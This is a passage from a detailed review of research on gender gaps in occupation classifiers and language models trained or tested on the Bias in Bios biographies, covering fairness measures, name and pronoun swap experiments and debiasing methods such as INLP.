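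De-Arteaga and colleagues found signs of something similar in their neural network, whose attention weights set how much each word counts in its summary of a biography. After scrubbing, the word "women" still received some weight in occupations with little or no gap. The researchers suggest the network may use gender to separate similar occupations with different proportions of women, such as physician and surgeon. Attention weights are only indirect evidence, because a word can receive weight without changing the prediction.

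The gap cannot settle such questions because it is calculated without information about how the classifier reached its predictions. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious". They show that different causal processes, some of which might seem fair and others unfair, can produce exactly the same statistics, so no oblivious measure can distinguish them. To find out whether a classifier responds to gender, a researcher has to change its input or examine how it works.

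### From a smaller share to an injustice

The theorem describes a change in proportions but does not establish whether the change is wrong. To judge that, De-Arteaga and colleagues rely on law professor Deborah Hellman's idea of compounding injustice. Hellman's *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017) starts with a 1969 American case about a company whose seniority system kept Black workers out of its better-paid jobs. The court prohibited the system because it carried earlier discrimination into the present.

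Hellman sets out the idea in more detail in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020). She argues that a harmful decision compounds an injustice only if the person making it takes the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for the decision. One of her examples is Aliyah, who lacks the skills employers want because her school was unjustly underfunded. An employer who turns her down for lack of skills compounds that injustice. Hellman regards this as a reason against the decision, but one that other reasons can outweigh, and she accepts that the employer has good reasons to want skilled staff.

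The argument applies to surgeons only if past injustice explains why so few of them are women, but Hellman does not require proof of that. She thinks a decision-maker should act on the best evidence available, and that the reason against the decision is stronger the more likely it is that injustice explains the pattern. Public policy may require more certainty. She finds it plausible that society steers women into lower-paid fields, so that even a career choice that seems free can have an unjust origin. A classifier that recognises male nurses less often than female nurses compounds an imbalance in the same mathematical sense, but the moral argument applies only if an injustice kept men out of nursing.

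Even with that assumption, the surgeons fit Hellman's account less well than Aliyah does. If discrimination kept women out of surgery, many of its victims never became surgeons, but the women the classifier misses did. These women may have suffered discrimination too, but the female share alone doesn't show that they did. They also have the qualification that Aliyah lacks, and the classifier is wrong about them. Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that accurate data reflect. One of her examples of the first is face recognition that works poorly for Black people because its makers trained it on too few Black faces. A classifier that misses female surgeons because it learned mainly from male ones would be a similar case. Better accuracy is at least part of the remedy for this kind of injustice.

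Other writers doubt that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, argues that an employer who applies a relevant criterion does not become involved in a past wrong merely because that wrong affected who meets the criterion. He objects instead to "patterned inequality", or inequality along lines such as race or gender, which feeds stereotypes and limits people's later opportunities even if it arose innocently. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, argues that a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off explains the same intuitions better.

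Eidelson's version suits the TPR gap better because it doesn't depend on the occupation's history. He also describes how such gaps could arise. Even the members of a disadvantaged group who would perform best tend to look less promising in advance, because they have less in common with the other top performers. But his objection depends entirely on consequences, so it matters even more whether the classifier affects who gets considered.

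The gap's effect on who gets a job depends on how recruiters use the classifier. If they ignore its output, the gap has no effect. If they also search by hand, as the recruiters at Jobindex do, they may find some of the people it missed. If they find half of the missed surgeons of each gender, the share found rises to 77.3% for women and 85.5% for men, and women make up 13.4% of the surgeons found, compared with 11.6% for the classifier alone. The hand search might also favour one gender.

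The effect would be larger if many recruiters relied on the same classifier, since they would all miss the same surgeons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a related argument by Creel and Hellman about lending. They argue that one bank's arbitrary mistake about a borrower may not be a moral problem in itself, but can become one if every bank uses the same program and the borrower cannot get a loan anywhere.

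## Gaps measured in trained classifiers and language models

Besides the bag-of-words classifier and the recurrent neural network, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a classifier on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. This classifier averages the embeddings of all the distinct words in a biography and predicts the occupation from that average.

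With names and pronouns left in the text, the correlation between an occupation's true positive rate gap and its share of women was 0.85 for the bag of words, 0.86 for the averaged embeddings and 0.82 for the recurrent network.

### The pattern across 28 occupations

When the bag-of-words classifier's gaps are plotted against the share of women in each occupation, the points rise from surgeons, near the lower left, to the mostly female occupations at the upper right. The signs of the gaps show that the minority gender in an occupation generally has the lower true positive rate.

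Chance is very unlikely to explain a correlation this strong. With 28 points, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.85 runs from about 0.70 to 0.93. This interval is only a rough guide, because the researchers picked the most common occupations rather than a random sample. Still, it is too wide to justify ranking the three classifiers by their correlations of 0.82, 0.85 and 0.86. The three results are also not independent, because all the classifiers learned from the same biographies and two started from the same embeddings.

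The pattern also appears in a later kind of model. Orgad and Belinkov measured their correlation of 0.78 in a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa.

### How imbalanced training data can produce a gap

A classifier learns to use any word that helps it predict the occupation in its training data. Pronouns help a great deal because many of the occupations are mostly male or mostly female.

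Take a biography that could belong to a surgeon or a physician. Suppose everything in it apart from the pronouns makes "surgeon" three times as likely as "physician". Men are 85.2% of the surgeons in the dataset but only about half of the physicians, so the word "he" raises the odds to 3 × 0.852 ÷ 0.5, or about 5 to 1. The word "she" lowers them to 3 × 0.148 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.9 to 1. A classifier that weighed the evidence this way would label the man a surgeon and the woman a physician, although their biographies are otherwise identical. (The calculation assumes that the rest of the text carries no information about gender within either occupation.)

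Among women with that biography, slightly more would be physicians than surgeons, so the classifier would make fewer mistakes overall by using the pronoun. But it would misclassify the women who are surgeons, and the true positive rate counts only them. A more accurate classifier can therefore have a larger gap.

Gender doesn't change the prediction when the other evidence is strong enough. If the rest of the biography favoured "surgeon" by 100 to 1, "she" would still leave odds of about 30 to 1. The size of the gap depends on how many biographies are borderline and on which other occupation the classifier is likely to confuse with the correct one. Changing "he" to "she" changes the odds between surgeon and nurse by a factor of more than 50, compared with about six between surgeon and physician. An occupation that is 60% female could have a negative gap if the classifier mostly confuses it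 with one that is 90% female, because "she" would then lower its odds.

Gender imbalance in an occupation can also produce a gap without any pronouns. The training set, 65% of the data, had about 1,300 biographies of female surgeons and about 7,600 of male surgeons. For rappers, the numbers were about 90 and 830. If women in these occupations describe their work differently from men, the classifiers had few examples of how women do so. Pronouns and names cannot explain the whole pattern, since the correlations stayed above 0.7 after scrubbing.

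The correlation is consistent with both explanations, and with a third, that women and men in an imbalanced occupation do different work. The classifiers' gaps did not cause the imbalances, because the biographies existed before the classifiers were trained. To show that the imbalance causes the gaps, a researcher has to change the share of women in each occupation in the training data, keep the rest as similar as possible, and see whether the gaps change.

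### Changing only the name in a language model's prompt

Prompting a language model does not train it on the labelled biographies, so the model cannot learn the share of women in each occupation directly from Bias in Bios. It may still have learned associations between gender and occupation from its much larger training text, which may include some of the biographies, since they come from public web pages.

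In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) tested whether a first name alone affects the true positive rate. They used four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). For each occupation, they took 135 biographies of women and 135 of men and blanked out the names and gendered pronouns. They then inserted each of 470 first names into every biography and asked the model for the person's occupation, which took more than 3.5 million prompts per model.

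One study measured, for each occupation, the correlation between a name's true positive rate and the percentage of women among Americans with that name. For Llama-3.1, the correlation was 0.68 for dietitians, who are mostly women, and −0.55 for pastors, who are mostly men. Differences between women's and men's work cannot explain these correlations, because the study put every name into the same biographies.

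One example biography describes a dietitian who works in corporate wellness and runs an online nutrition coaching practice. Llama-3.1 predicted "dietitian" when the name was Bonnie, Laquinta or Ivory, and "personal trainer" when it was Hunter, Duc or Dakota. The predictions differed even though the biography mentions pregnancy and being a new mother.

To look for an explanation, An and colleagues also measured how feminine each model's internal representation of each name was, using a direction that separates words such as "she" and "he". They then checked whether more feminine representations went with a higher probability for the correct occupation. Across the 28 occupations, the results agreed moderately with the effects of names on the true positive rate, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for Llama-3.1 and 0.76 for Mistral-7B. The internal measure failed to predict the bias for some occupations,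 including nurse, and wrongly predicted a bias for others, including physician.

These correlations measure how consistently the rate follows the name's gender, but not how many percentage points it changes by, so they cannot be compared with an RMS gap.

### A small model before and after training on biographies

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* tests Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on the easier task of choosing between two related occupations, such as nurse and physician. The unmodified model was right 83.4% of the time and had a summary gap of 10.32, probably an RMS gap in percentage points, although the paper's definition leaves out the square root.

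The researchers then trained the model on 27,752 real biographies, with equal numbers from each occupation. The gap rose to 13.18 and accuracy fell to 80.1%. Making the occupations the same size does not balance the genders within them, so the model could still learn that most surgeons are men. But the result comes from one small model, and a change of this size could be partly due to chance.

The model then generated its own biographies and was trained on them, in a cycle repeated five times. When each new biography continued the first 30 tokens of a real one, the gap reached 20.37 in the fourth round and was 19.38 in the fifth. When the model generated whole biographies after being given three real examples, the gap peaked at 18.82 in the second round. By the fifth, it had fallen to 13.45, close to where it started, and accuracy had dropped to 71.7%.

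### Llama models and seven debiasing methods

Lin and colleagues report much larger gaps. They prompted Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (3 billion) to predict occupations. Unmodified Llama-3.1 correctly predicted the occupations of 69.2% of the men and 76.4% of the women. Its RMS gap was 28.5 percentage points, about twice the 14.4 that He and colleagues measured for BERT after training it on the biographies.

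Lin and colleagues compared the unmodified models with seven debiasing methods:

- Auto-Debias trains the model further, using automatically chosen prompts that expose its bias.
- Prefix Prompting adds an instruction to be fair.
- Self-Debiasing first asks the model which answers rely on invalid assumptions.
- DDP rewrites the prompt using a causal account of how training data link social groups to decisions.
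- IG² finds neurons that contribute to a difference between two groups and suppresses them.
- Forward bias attribution (FBA) and backward bias attribution (BBA) are the team's own methods.

FBA and BBA start by finding the words, such as "nurturing", that push the model most strongly towards one gender. FBA has the model predict the gender of a person described by such a word, and identifies the neurons that contribute most to a confident prediction. BBA gives the model the gender, and identifies the neurons that contribute most to differences in the words the model then chooses. Both methods fix the selected neurons at a constant value just before the model produces its output.

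| Method | Llama-3.1 accuracy | Llama-3.1 Gap-TPR | Llama-3.1 RMS gap | Llama-3.2 accuracy | Llama-3.2 Gap-TPR | Llama-3.2 RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 6.05 | 28.50 | 71.5% | 4.50 | 25.61 |
| Auto-Debias | 72.3% | 6.14 | 28.43 | 71.8% | 4.29 | 27.29 |
| Prefix Prompting | 73.7% | 7.30 | 28.85 | 70.5% | 5.38 | 30.88 |
| Self-Debiasing | 76.5% | 5.54 | 25.87 | 70.7% | 5.44 | 30.23 |
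| DDP | 77.1% | 5.72 | 30.41 | 54.9% | 1.20 | 29.08 |
| IG² | 71.4% | 4.42 | 27.83 | 72.0% | 3.79 | 25.13 |
| FBA | 73.4% | 5.86 | 26.43 | 77.3% | 2.38 | 14.90 |
| BBA | 71.2% | 1.39 | 6.53 | 75.0% | 1.02 | 10.48 |

All three prompting methods increased the RMS gap on Llama-3.2, and only Self-Debiasing reduced it on Llama-3.1. BBA had by far the smallest gaps on both models.

The accuracy figures are a reason to doubt that comparison. Overall accuracy is the average of the men's and women's accuracies, weighted by their numbers, so the three figures determine the share of men in the sample. In 13 of the 16 rows of results, that share is between 54% and 55%. It is about 61% for BBA on Llama-3.1, 47% for BBA on Llama-3.2 and 52% for FBA on Llama-3.2. These three results also have the smallest RMS gaps. Lin and colleagues may have scored them on different biographies or left out some answers,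 and either could have changed the gap.

### What "Gap-TPR" measures

He and colleagues report separate figures for each gender for five models, and for all five the corresponding measure is within 0.04 points of the pooled accuracy difference. In Lin and colleagues' results, the two numbers are within 0.1 points of each other in only two of 16 cases.

Their Gap-TPR cannot be the mean absolute gap either. No single gap can exceed 100 points, so the square of the RMS gap can be at most 100 times the mean absolute gap. For unmodified Llama-3.1, the RMS gap is 28.5, which squares to 812, but 100 times the Gap-TPR of 6.05 is 605. Gap-TPR could still be the signed mean of the 28 gaps. Large gaps in favour of women would then mostly cancel out large gaps in favour of men, which would explain how a Gap-TPR of 6.05 can accompany an RMS gap of 28.5.

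### How a small sample could inflate the RMS gap

Lin and colleagues used a reduced version of the dataset, Laboratoire Hubert Curien's *Bias_in_Bios_stratify*, which has 100,000 biographies for training, 2,000 for testing and 2,000 for development. They do not say which part they used.

If the measurements used the 2,000 test biographies, and these have the same mix as the full dataset, the sample would contain about ten female surgeons, nine male nurses, one or two male dietitians and possibly no female rappers. With a single male dietitian, the true positive rate for men is zero or 100%. Suppose the model recognises 72% of dietitians of each gender, so that the true gap is zero. The measured gap would still be about −28 points if the model recognised that one man and +72 if it missed him.

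Squaring the gaps prevents such errors from cancelling out. A gap of 72 points in one occupation would produce an RMS gap of 13.6 even if the other 27 gaps were zero. That is more than twice BBA's 6.53 on Llama-3.1, so BBA's result would have required some luck in a sample this small.

The 100,000 training biographies would contain about 73 male dietitians and 34 female rappers, so chance would affect the result much less. Without knowing which part the team used, one cannot tell how much of the 28.5 points comes from the model rather than the sample.

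### Do stronger models have smaller gaps?

The available measurements do not show whether larger or more accurate models have smaller gaps. Llama-3.1 is larger than Llama-3.2 and was slightly more accurate, but its RMS gap was about three points larger. BERT is much smaller than either and had a smaller gap than both, but He and colleagues trained it for the task. The result for Qwen2.5-0.5B is hard to compare with these because the model had only two occupations to choose from. Kher and colleagues tested 16 models under the same conditions and found that the gap did not shrink steadily as accuracy rose, but they used a different measure of the gap.

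These language models are all small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and An and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would behave the same way. A better test would compare several sizes of one model family, using the same prompt and all 99,335 test biographies.

A perfect classifier has no gaps, but higher accuracy alone would not guarantee a small RMS gap. If a classifier missed all 34 or so female rappers in the full test set and got everyone else right, its accuracy would be 99.97%, but its RMS gap would be 18.9 points, larger than BERT's.

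## Experiments that remove or swap gender words

De-Arteaga and colleagues edited the biographies in two ways to find out whether a classifier responds to words such as "she". They deleted the explicit gender indicators to see whether a gap remained, and they changed every "she" to "he" to see whether the same biography got a different label.

### Deleting names and pronouns

Scrubbing removed the person's first name and eleven words: "he", "she", "his", "her", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". The researchers retrained all three classifiers on the scrubbed text. Accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps shrank, though they remained very large for some occupations. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its female share fell only moderately.

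| Classifier | Correlation, full text | Correlation, scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The correlation does not measure the size of the gaps, but the RMS gap does, and Romanov and colleagues found that it fell by just over a third after scrubbing. Names and pronouns therefore account for part of the gap, but it is hard to determine exactly how much, because a classifier trained without pronouns can learn to rely more on other words associated with gender.

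De-Arteaga and colleagues compare scrubbing to the curtain that orchestras use for blind auditions. The jury can't see the candidates but may still hear their shoes, so orchestras also put down a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off. Deleting pronouns is like using only the curtain, because other words in a biography can still reveal gender. Scrubbing is easy to do and reduces accuracy only slightly, and some later work, such as *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024), uses it as a baseline for debiasing methods.

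### How much gender the remaining text reveals

If scrubbed biographies carried no information about gender within an occupation, the gap would be zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested for this information by training classifiers to predict a person's gender from the scrubbed text.

A classifier could do well at guessing gender by recognising occupations, for example by guessing "woman" for every nurse. To prevent that, the researchers kept only the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 training biographies of each gender, and drew 1,000 biographies of women and 1,000 of men from each. They balanced the test data in the same way, so knowing the occupation didn't help and random guessing would be right half the time. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%.

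That is a weak clue to any one person's gender, since both classifiers were wrong about a third of the time. But a TPR gap is a difference between averages over many people, so even a weak clue can affect it. The test also left out some of the most imbalanced occupations, such as dietitian and rapper.

Deleting more words would not solve the problem. The researchers plotted how strongly each word in the vocabulary correlated with gender and concluded that there were far too many gender-related words to delete them all.

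A language model that writes a text can add its own clues about gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job-matching profiles. They combined each profile with 40 names, half of them female, for 1,200 résumés per model. They then removed the names and personal details and neutralised gendered job titles, for example by changing "Beraterin" (a female consultant) to "Berater".

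A simple classifier could still reliably identify which résumés a model had written for a woman's name. Every profile appeared with both women's and men's names, but the models used slightly different neutral words for women and men with the same qualifications. Applicants who ask a language model to write their CV may therefore be adding clues to their gender that scrubbing will not remove.

### Words that stand in for pronouns

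De-Arteaga and colleagues used their recurrent network's attention weights to look for "proxies", words a classifier might use in place of the deleted ones. They added up the weight each word received when the network predicted gender from scrubbed text. Over several runs, the words with the highest totals were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female".

Next they compared two networks that predicted occupations, one trained on full biographies and one on scrubbed ones. The second network gave "women" more weight in every occupation. The other words showed a similar pattern, though the increase for "husband" was smaller. The researchers took this as a sign that the network was using these words as proxies for gender.

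That conclusion is uncertain for two reasons. The attention weights in a biography always add up to one, so deleting "she" and "her" leaves more weight for the other words. If the deleted words had 20% of the weight, every remaining word's weight would rise by a quarter, even if the network had learned nothing new about "women". "Women" can also describe someone's work, as in a biography of a physician who specialises in women's health.

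Researchers can use attention weights to find possible proxies, but a high weight doesn't prove that a proxy changes any predictions. To test this directly, they could delete "women", or replace "husband" with "wife", and count how many predicted occupations change.

The researchers also gave full biographies to the network trained on scrubbed ones. It put a lot of weight on "she", a word that was not in its training biographies. They attribute this to the network's initial word embeddings, which came from other web text and already contained information about "she". Anyone who trains such a classifier on scrubbed biographies should therefore also scrub the ones it later classifies.

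### Swapping "he" and "she"

De-Arteaga and colleagues ran the swapping test on the classifiers trained on full biographies. They deleted first names from the test biographies, replaced the other gender indicators with their opposites, and compared the new predictions with the original ones. The test resembles field experiments in which researchers answer job advertisements with made-up résumés that differ only in the applicant's name.

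Swapping the pronouns and deleting the names changed the predictions for 5.5% of the 99,335 test biographies with the bag of words, 12.2% with averaged embeddings and 4.6% with the recurrent network. Some of these changes may have come from deleting the names. A third version of each biography, with the name deleted and the pronouns unchanged, would have separated the two effects.

The researchers then looked at people whom the bag-of-words classifier mislabelled before the swap but labelled correctly after it. The table shows the most common of these changes, relative to the size of the group.

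| Person | Label with original words | Correct label, given after the swap | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Model | Rapper | 14.7% |
| Woman | Teacher | Pastor | 8.5% |
| Woman | Professor | Software engineer | 6.5% |
| Woman | Professor | Surgeon | 4.8% |
| Woman | Physician | Surgeon | 3.8% |
| Man | Attorney | Paralegal | 7.1% |
| Man | Architect | Interior designer | 4.7% |
| Man | Professor | Dietitian | 4.3% |
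| Man | Photographer | Interior designer | 3.5% |
| Man | Teacher | Yoga teacher | 3.3% |

In most of these cases, the classifier had originally predicted an occupation with a larger share of the person's gender. For example, it labelled some female rappers as models, but no longer did so when the pronouns in their biographies were changed to "he".

"Bias in Bios" defines each percentage as a share of the people whom the classifier labelled correctly only after the swap, but the numbers do not fit that definition. For male yoga teachers, the shares for the 27 possible wrong labels would have to add up to 100%, so at least one would be 3.7% or more. That label would rank above "teacher", which has 3.3%, but the table shows no such entry. The percentages probably refer to a larger group, possibly everyone of that gender in the occupation. In that case, the table's most striking figure, 14.7%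 for female rappers, would represent only five people, because the test set has about 34 female rappers and five out of 34 is 14.7%.

The same reading would mean that the classifier labeled 8.6% of the female surgeons as surgeons only when their biographies used male words. That is about half of the 16.5-point gap for surgeons, although the swap may also have made the classifier mislabel some other women it had labeled correctly.

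De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that the test shows what the classifier would predict if a biography used the other gender's words, not what it would predict if the person were of the other gender. If a female surgeon had been born male, she might have trained elsewhere, chosen another specialty or written a different biography, and changing "she" to "he" doesn't account for those differences.

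### When the two measures disagree

The share of predictions that change after swapping gender words can serve as an alternative to the TPR gap. Computing it doesn't require knowing people's true occupations, and it compares each biography with its swapped version instead of comparing women with men. But either measure can be zero when the other is not.

A hypothetical classifier ignores gender words and labels people surgeons if their biographies mention operating. Among ten female and ten male surgeons, five of the women's biographies and eight of the men's mention it. Swapping pronouns doesn't change any predictions, but the true positive rate is 0.50 for women and 0.80 for men, a gap of −0.30.

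The second classifier uses pronouns only in borderline cases, where it predicts "surgeon" if the text says "he". Suppose that of ten female surgeons, seven have clear biographies, one is borderline, and two would be missed whatever the pronoun. Of ten male surgeons, five are clear, two are borderline, and three would be missed. The classifier correctly identifies seven women and seven men, so there is no gap. After the swap, it also identifies the borderline woman but misses the two borderline men.

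| Classifier | TPR, women | TPR, men | TPR gap | Predictions changed by swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores gender words | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0 of 20 |
| Uses pronouns in borderline cases | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 3 of 20 |

The first classifier would pass a swapping test, but a recruiter who relied on it would find five women and eight men from a group with equal numbers of each. The second has no true positive rate gap, although its predictions for some people depend on a pronoun.

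Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, found both kinds of disagreement in Bias in Bios. They made a female and a male version of each biography and subtracted the male versions' true positive rate from the female versions'. This "swap effect" is a net figure. If two people get the correct label only with the female wording and two others only with the male wording, the effect is zero even though four predictions changed.

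In one experiment, the weights of the gender words in a trained bag-of-words classifier were set to zero. The swap effect was then necessarily zero for every occupation, but most occupations still had a TPR gap, as with the first invented classifier. The result also shows that gaps can remain even when the classifier isn't retrained and so has no chance to learn new proxies.

With the gender words at their normal weights, the two measures had opposite signs for seven occupations, including these three:

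| Occupation | TPR gap | Swap effect |
|---|---|---|
| DJ | −0.115 | +0.008 |
| Physician | +0.105 | −0.005 |
| Pastor | +0.013 | −0.088 |

The results for pastors resemble those of the second invented classifier. Female wording lowered the true positive rate by 8.8 percentage points compared with male wording, yet the classifier recognised female pastors slightly more often than male ones. The rest of the text in the women's biographies must have been easier to recognise as a pastor's, which offset the effect of the female wording. For physicians and DJs, gender words had almost no net effect, so their gaps of more than ten points must come mainly from other text.

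Chen and colleagues also trained the language model BERT on the biographies. Its RMS gap was 7.5 percentage points, while the RMS of the swap effects was only 1.5 points. These values cannot be compared with other papers' results, because the team kept the first sentence of each biography and blanked out only the job title. That made the task much easier, and BERT was right 95.6% of the time.

### Gender swaps in language models

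Language models often change their answers after an edit that leaves the meaning unchanged. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and a model with 8 billion parameters changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only reworded one sentence, it changed 14.1%. Without that comparison, the 14.9% would look like strong evidence of gender bias.

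They then ran a similar test on 4,472 biographies from Bias in Bios, with equal numbers of female professors, male professors, female nurses and male nurses. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B had to choose between "professor" and "nurse" for each biography. Each model received the original, a version with the gender words swapped, and a paraphrase that changed about the same share of the text. Swapping the gender words changed the answer only slightly more often than paraphrasing did. The difference was 0.6 percentage points for the smaller model and 0.7 points for the larger one, or roughly 30 biographies for each.

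The effect was clearer in the models' underlying scores. Female wording lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of its odds against "nurse") by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 0.6. A 50% chance of the label "professor" would drop to about 38%. Few biographies were near 50%, however. The log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer.

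Professors and nurses are easy to tell apart, so the same shift could change more predictions for a pair such as surgeon and physician, where more biographies are likely to be borderline. The TPR gap and the changed-prediction rate both count only final labels, so neither would reflect a shift too small to change a label.

Experiments with résumés usually use judgements that have no correct answer, so they can measure the effect of a swap but not a TPR gap. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made female and male versions of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills in both versions. Five language models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, estimated a salary for each version, first in the role of an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations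 of model and role.

The women's and men's versions differed in their descriptions as well as their names, titles and pronouns. The women's used words such as "empathetic" and the men's used words such as "decisive", because people often describe women and men in these ways. To separate the two influences, the team took 300 of the résumés, combined each gender's name, title and pronouns with each set of descriptions, and tested four models on the results. The table shows the findings for the ordinary recruiter.

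| Model | Effect of male name, title and pronouns | Effect of male-coded descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (could be chance) | +1.03% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% |

In the senior role, the name, title and pronouns had a clear effect only for Llama, but the descriptions raised the estimate for all four models. Deleting names and pronouns would therefore have left much of the difference. Some of the descriptions may also have seemed relevant to pay, since one man's résumé said "technical lead" where the woman's said "people manager".

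Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found differences in the opposite direction, consistently favouring women over men and Black candidates over white ones. They changed the names on real résumés from the information technology sector and asked models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt told the model to avoid bias. Simple prompts produced little difference between groups, but interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points by race or gender when the researchers added details about a real company or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

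The two teams used different models, prompts and résumés, any of which could explain why their results disagree. A model might also estimate lower salaries for women and still be more willing to interview them. Neither result predicts whether the same model would recognise female surgeons less often than male ones.

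## Experiments that change the model or its training

Researchers can also leave the biographies as they are and change how a classifier represents or learns from them. Most of these methods try to remove information about gender from the numbers that represent a word or a whole biography. Others add a penalty during training.

### Removing gender from word embeddings

Each word embedding is a vector, or position in space, and the step from "he" to "she" points in roughly the same direction as the step from "man" to "woman". Prost and colleagues tested a well-known debiasing method from 2016, by Bolukbasi and others, which uses this regularity:

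1. Take pairs such as "she" and "he" and find the direction in which their vectors mostly differ. This is the gender direction.
2. For every word that should be neutral, such as "surgeon", subtract the part of its vector that lies along the gender direction.
3. Adjust each gendered pair so that its two words differ only along that direction.

Gendered words such as "she" keep their gender under this method. Prost and colleagues compared it with a variant they call strong debiasing, which treats every word as neutral, so "she" and "he" end up with the same vector. They trained a recurrent network on each set of embeddings, and another on scrubbed text. They then tried to predict each person's gender from each network's internal summary of the biography.

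| Embeddings | Accuracy | Mean absolute gap | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Unmodified, scrubbed text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Ordinary debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Ordinary debiasing made the gap about 31% larger. Prost and colleagues think this happened because it removed noise. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, but in the unmodified embeddings each has a small gender component. Averaged over whole biographies, these components overlap so much between women and men that they barely distinguish the two. The gendered words alone separate women from men clearly. Ordinary debiasing deletes the gender component of the neutral words and keeps that of "she" and "he", which makes a person's gender easier to detect.

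This explanation is plausible but perhaps incomplete. The network's attention layer already let it pick out the pronouns, and gender became only slightly easier to guess (88% instead of 86%).

The team also tried the two parts of strong debiasing separately. Giving both words in each pair the same vector reduced the gap to 0.080. Removing the gender direction from every word, without merging the pairs, increased it to 0.103, probably because "she" and "he" also differ in other directions, so the network could still tell them apart. Strong debiasing and scrubbing had practically the same gap, but strong debiasing lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for scrubbing.

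### A training penalty based on names

Romanov and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't require anyone's gender or race, because employers often lack this information or may not legally use it. Their method uses people's names during training, but the finished classifier does not need them.

Training a classifier normally means minimising a "loss", a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The researchers added a second term:

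total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They calculated one version of the penalty as follows:

1. Average the embeddings of each person's first and last names.
2. Sort the people into clusters with similar name embeddings.
3. Within each occupation, calculate the average probability that the classifier gives to the correct occupation for each cluster.
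4. Penalise the squared differences between these averages.

If the classifier assigns surgeons the correct occupation with a higher average probability in a cluster of mostly male names than in one of mostly female names, the penalty reduces the difference. Names also carry information about race, and one of the 12 clusters in the team's demonstration contained mostly Asian names. A second version of the penalty doesn't use clusters and instead reduces the covariance between the probability of the correct occupation and the name embedding.

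To test the method, the team still needed to know people's race, which the biographies do not record. They labeled each first name and surname as white or non-white, according to the majority of people with that name in an existing dataset. If a person's first name and surname had the same label, the person got that label. If the labels differed, the researchers chose one of the two at random. They acknowledge that such labels are crude and can be wrong.

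Wrong gender labels usually make a gap look smaller. If a fifth of the people in each labelled group really belonged to the other, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 6.

The table shows the results without the penalty and with the setting that reduced the gender gap most. Romanov and colleagues report the average of the 28 true positive rates instead of accuracy.

| Text | Penalty | Average TPR | RMS gender gap | RMS race gap |
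|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | None | 0.788 | 0.173 | 0.051 |
| Full | Clusters, λ = 2 | 0.781 | 0.165 | 0.047 |
| Scrubbed | None | 0.785 | 0.111 | 0.049 |
| Scrubbed | Clusters, λ = 1 | 0.782 | 0.107 | 0.048 |

On full text, the penalty reduced the gender gap by 0.008, while scrubbing alone reduced it by 0.062. The race gap hardly changed in either case.

The researchers attribute the weak result partly to overfitting. The classifier had a vocabulary of more than 11,000 words, so it could reduce the penalty on the training biographies in ways that did not carry over to new ones. With λ = 2 on scrubbed text, the gender gap was 0.05 on the training data but 0.112 on the test data. The covariance penalty worked much better on a simpler dataset, where the classifier predicted people's income from a few attributes, including sex. It reduced the RMS gender gap from 0.299 to 0.163, while the average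 true positive rate fell only from 0.795 to 0.790.

### Projecting out one direction after another

The debiasing method in *Null It Out*, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works on vectors that represent whole biographies. It learns from the data which directions reveal gender instead of starting from a list of word pairs.

1. Train a linear classifier to guess gender from the vectors. It multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.
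2. Treat the weights as a direction, w, and subtract from each vector x the part that lies along it: x − (w·x ÷ w·w)w. The classifier's total is now the same for everyone, so it can no longer distinguish women from men.
3. Train another gender classifier on the new vectors, because other directions may also reveal gender, and remove its direction too.
4. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common gender, or for a fixed number of rounds.
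5. Train a new occupation classifier on the final vectors.

For the biographies, the researchers trained each gender classifier on people in a single, randomly chosen occupation. They did this because the TPR gap compares men and women within one occupation. Training on all occupations at once might have hidden gender in the dataset as a whole but left it detectable among nurses, for example.

They tried the method on three representations of the full text, including names and pronouns: a bag of words, summed FastText word embeddings, and the output of BERT.

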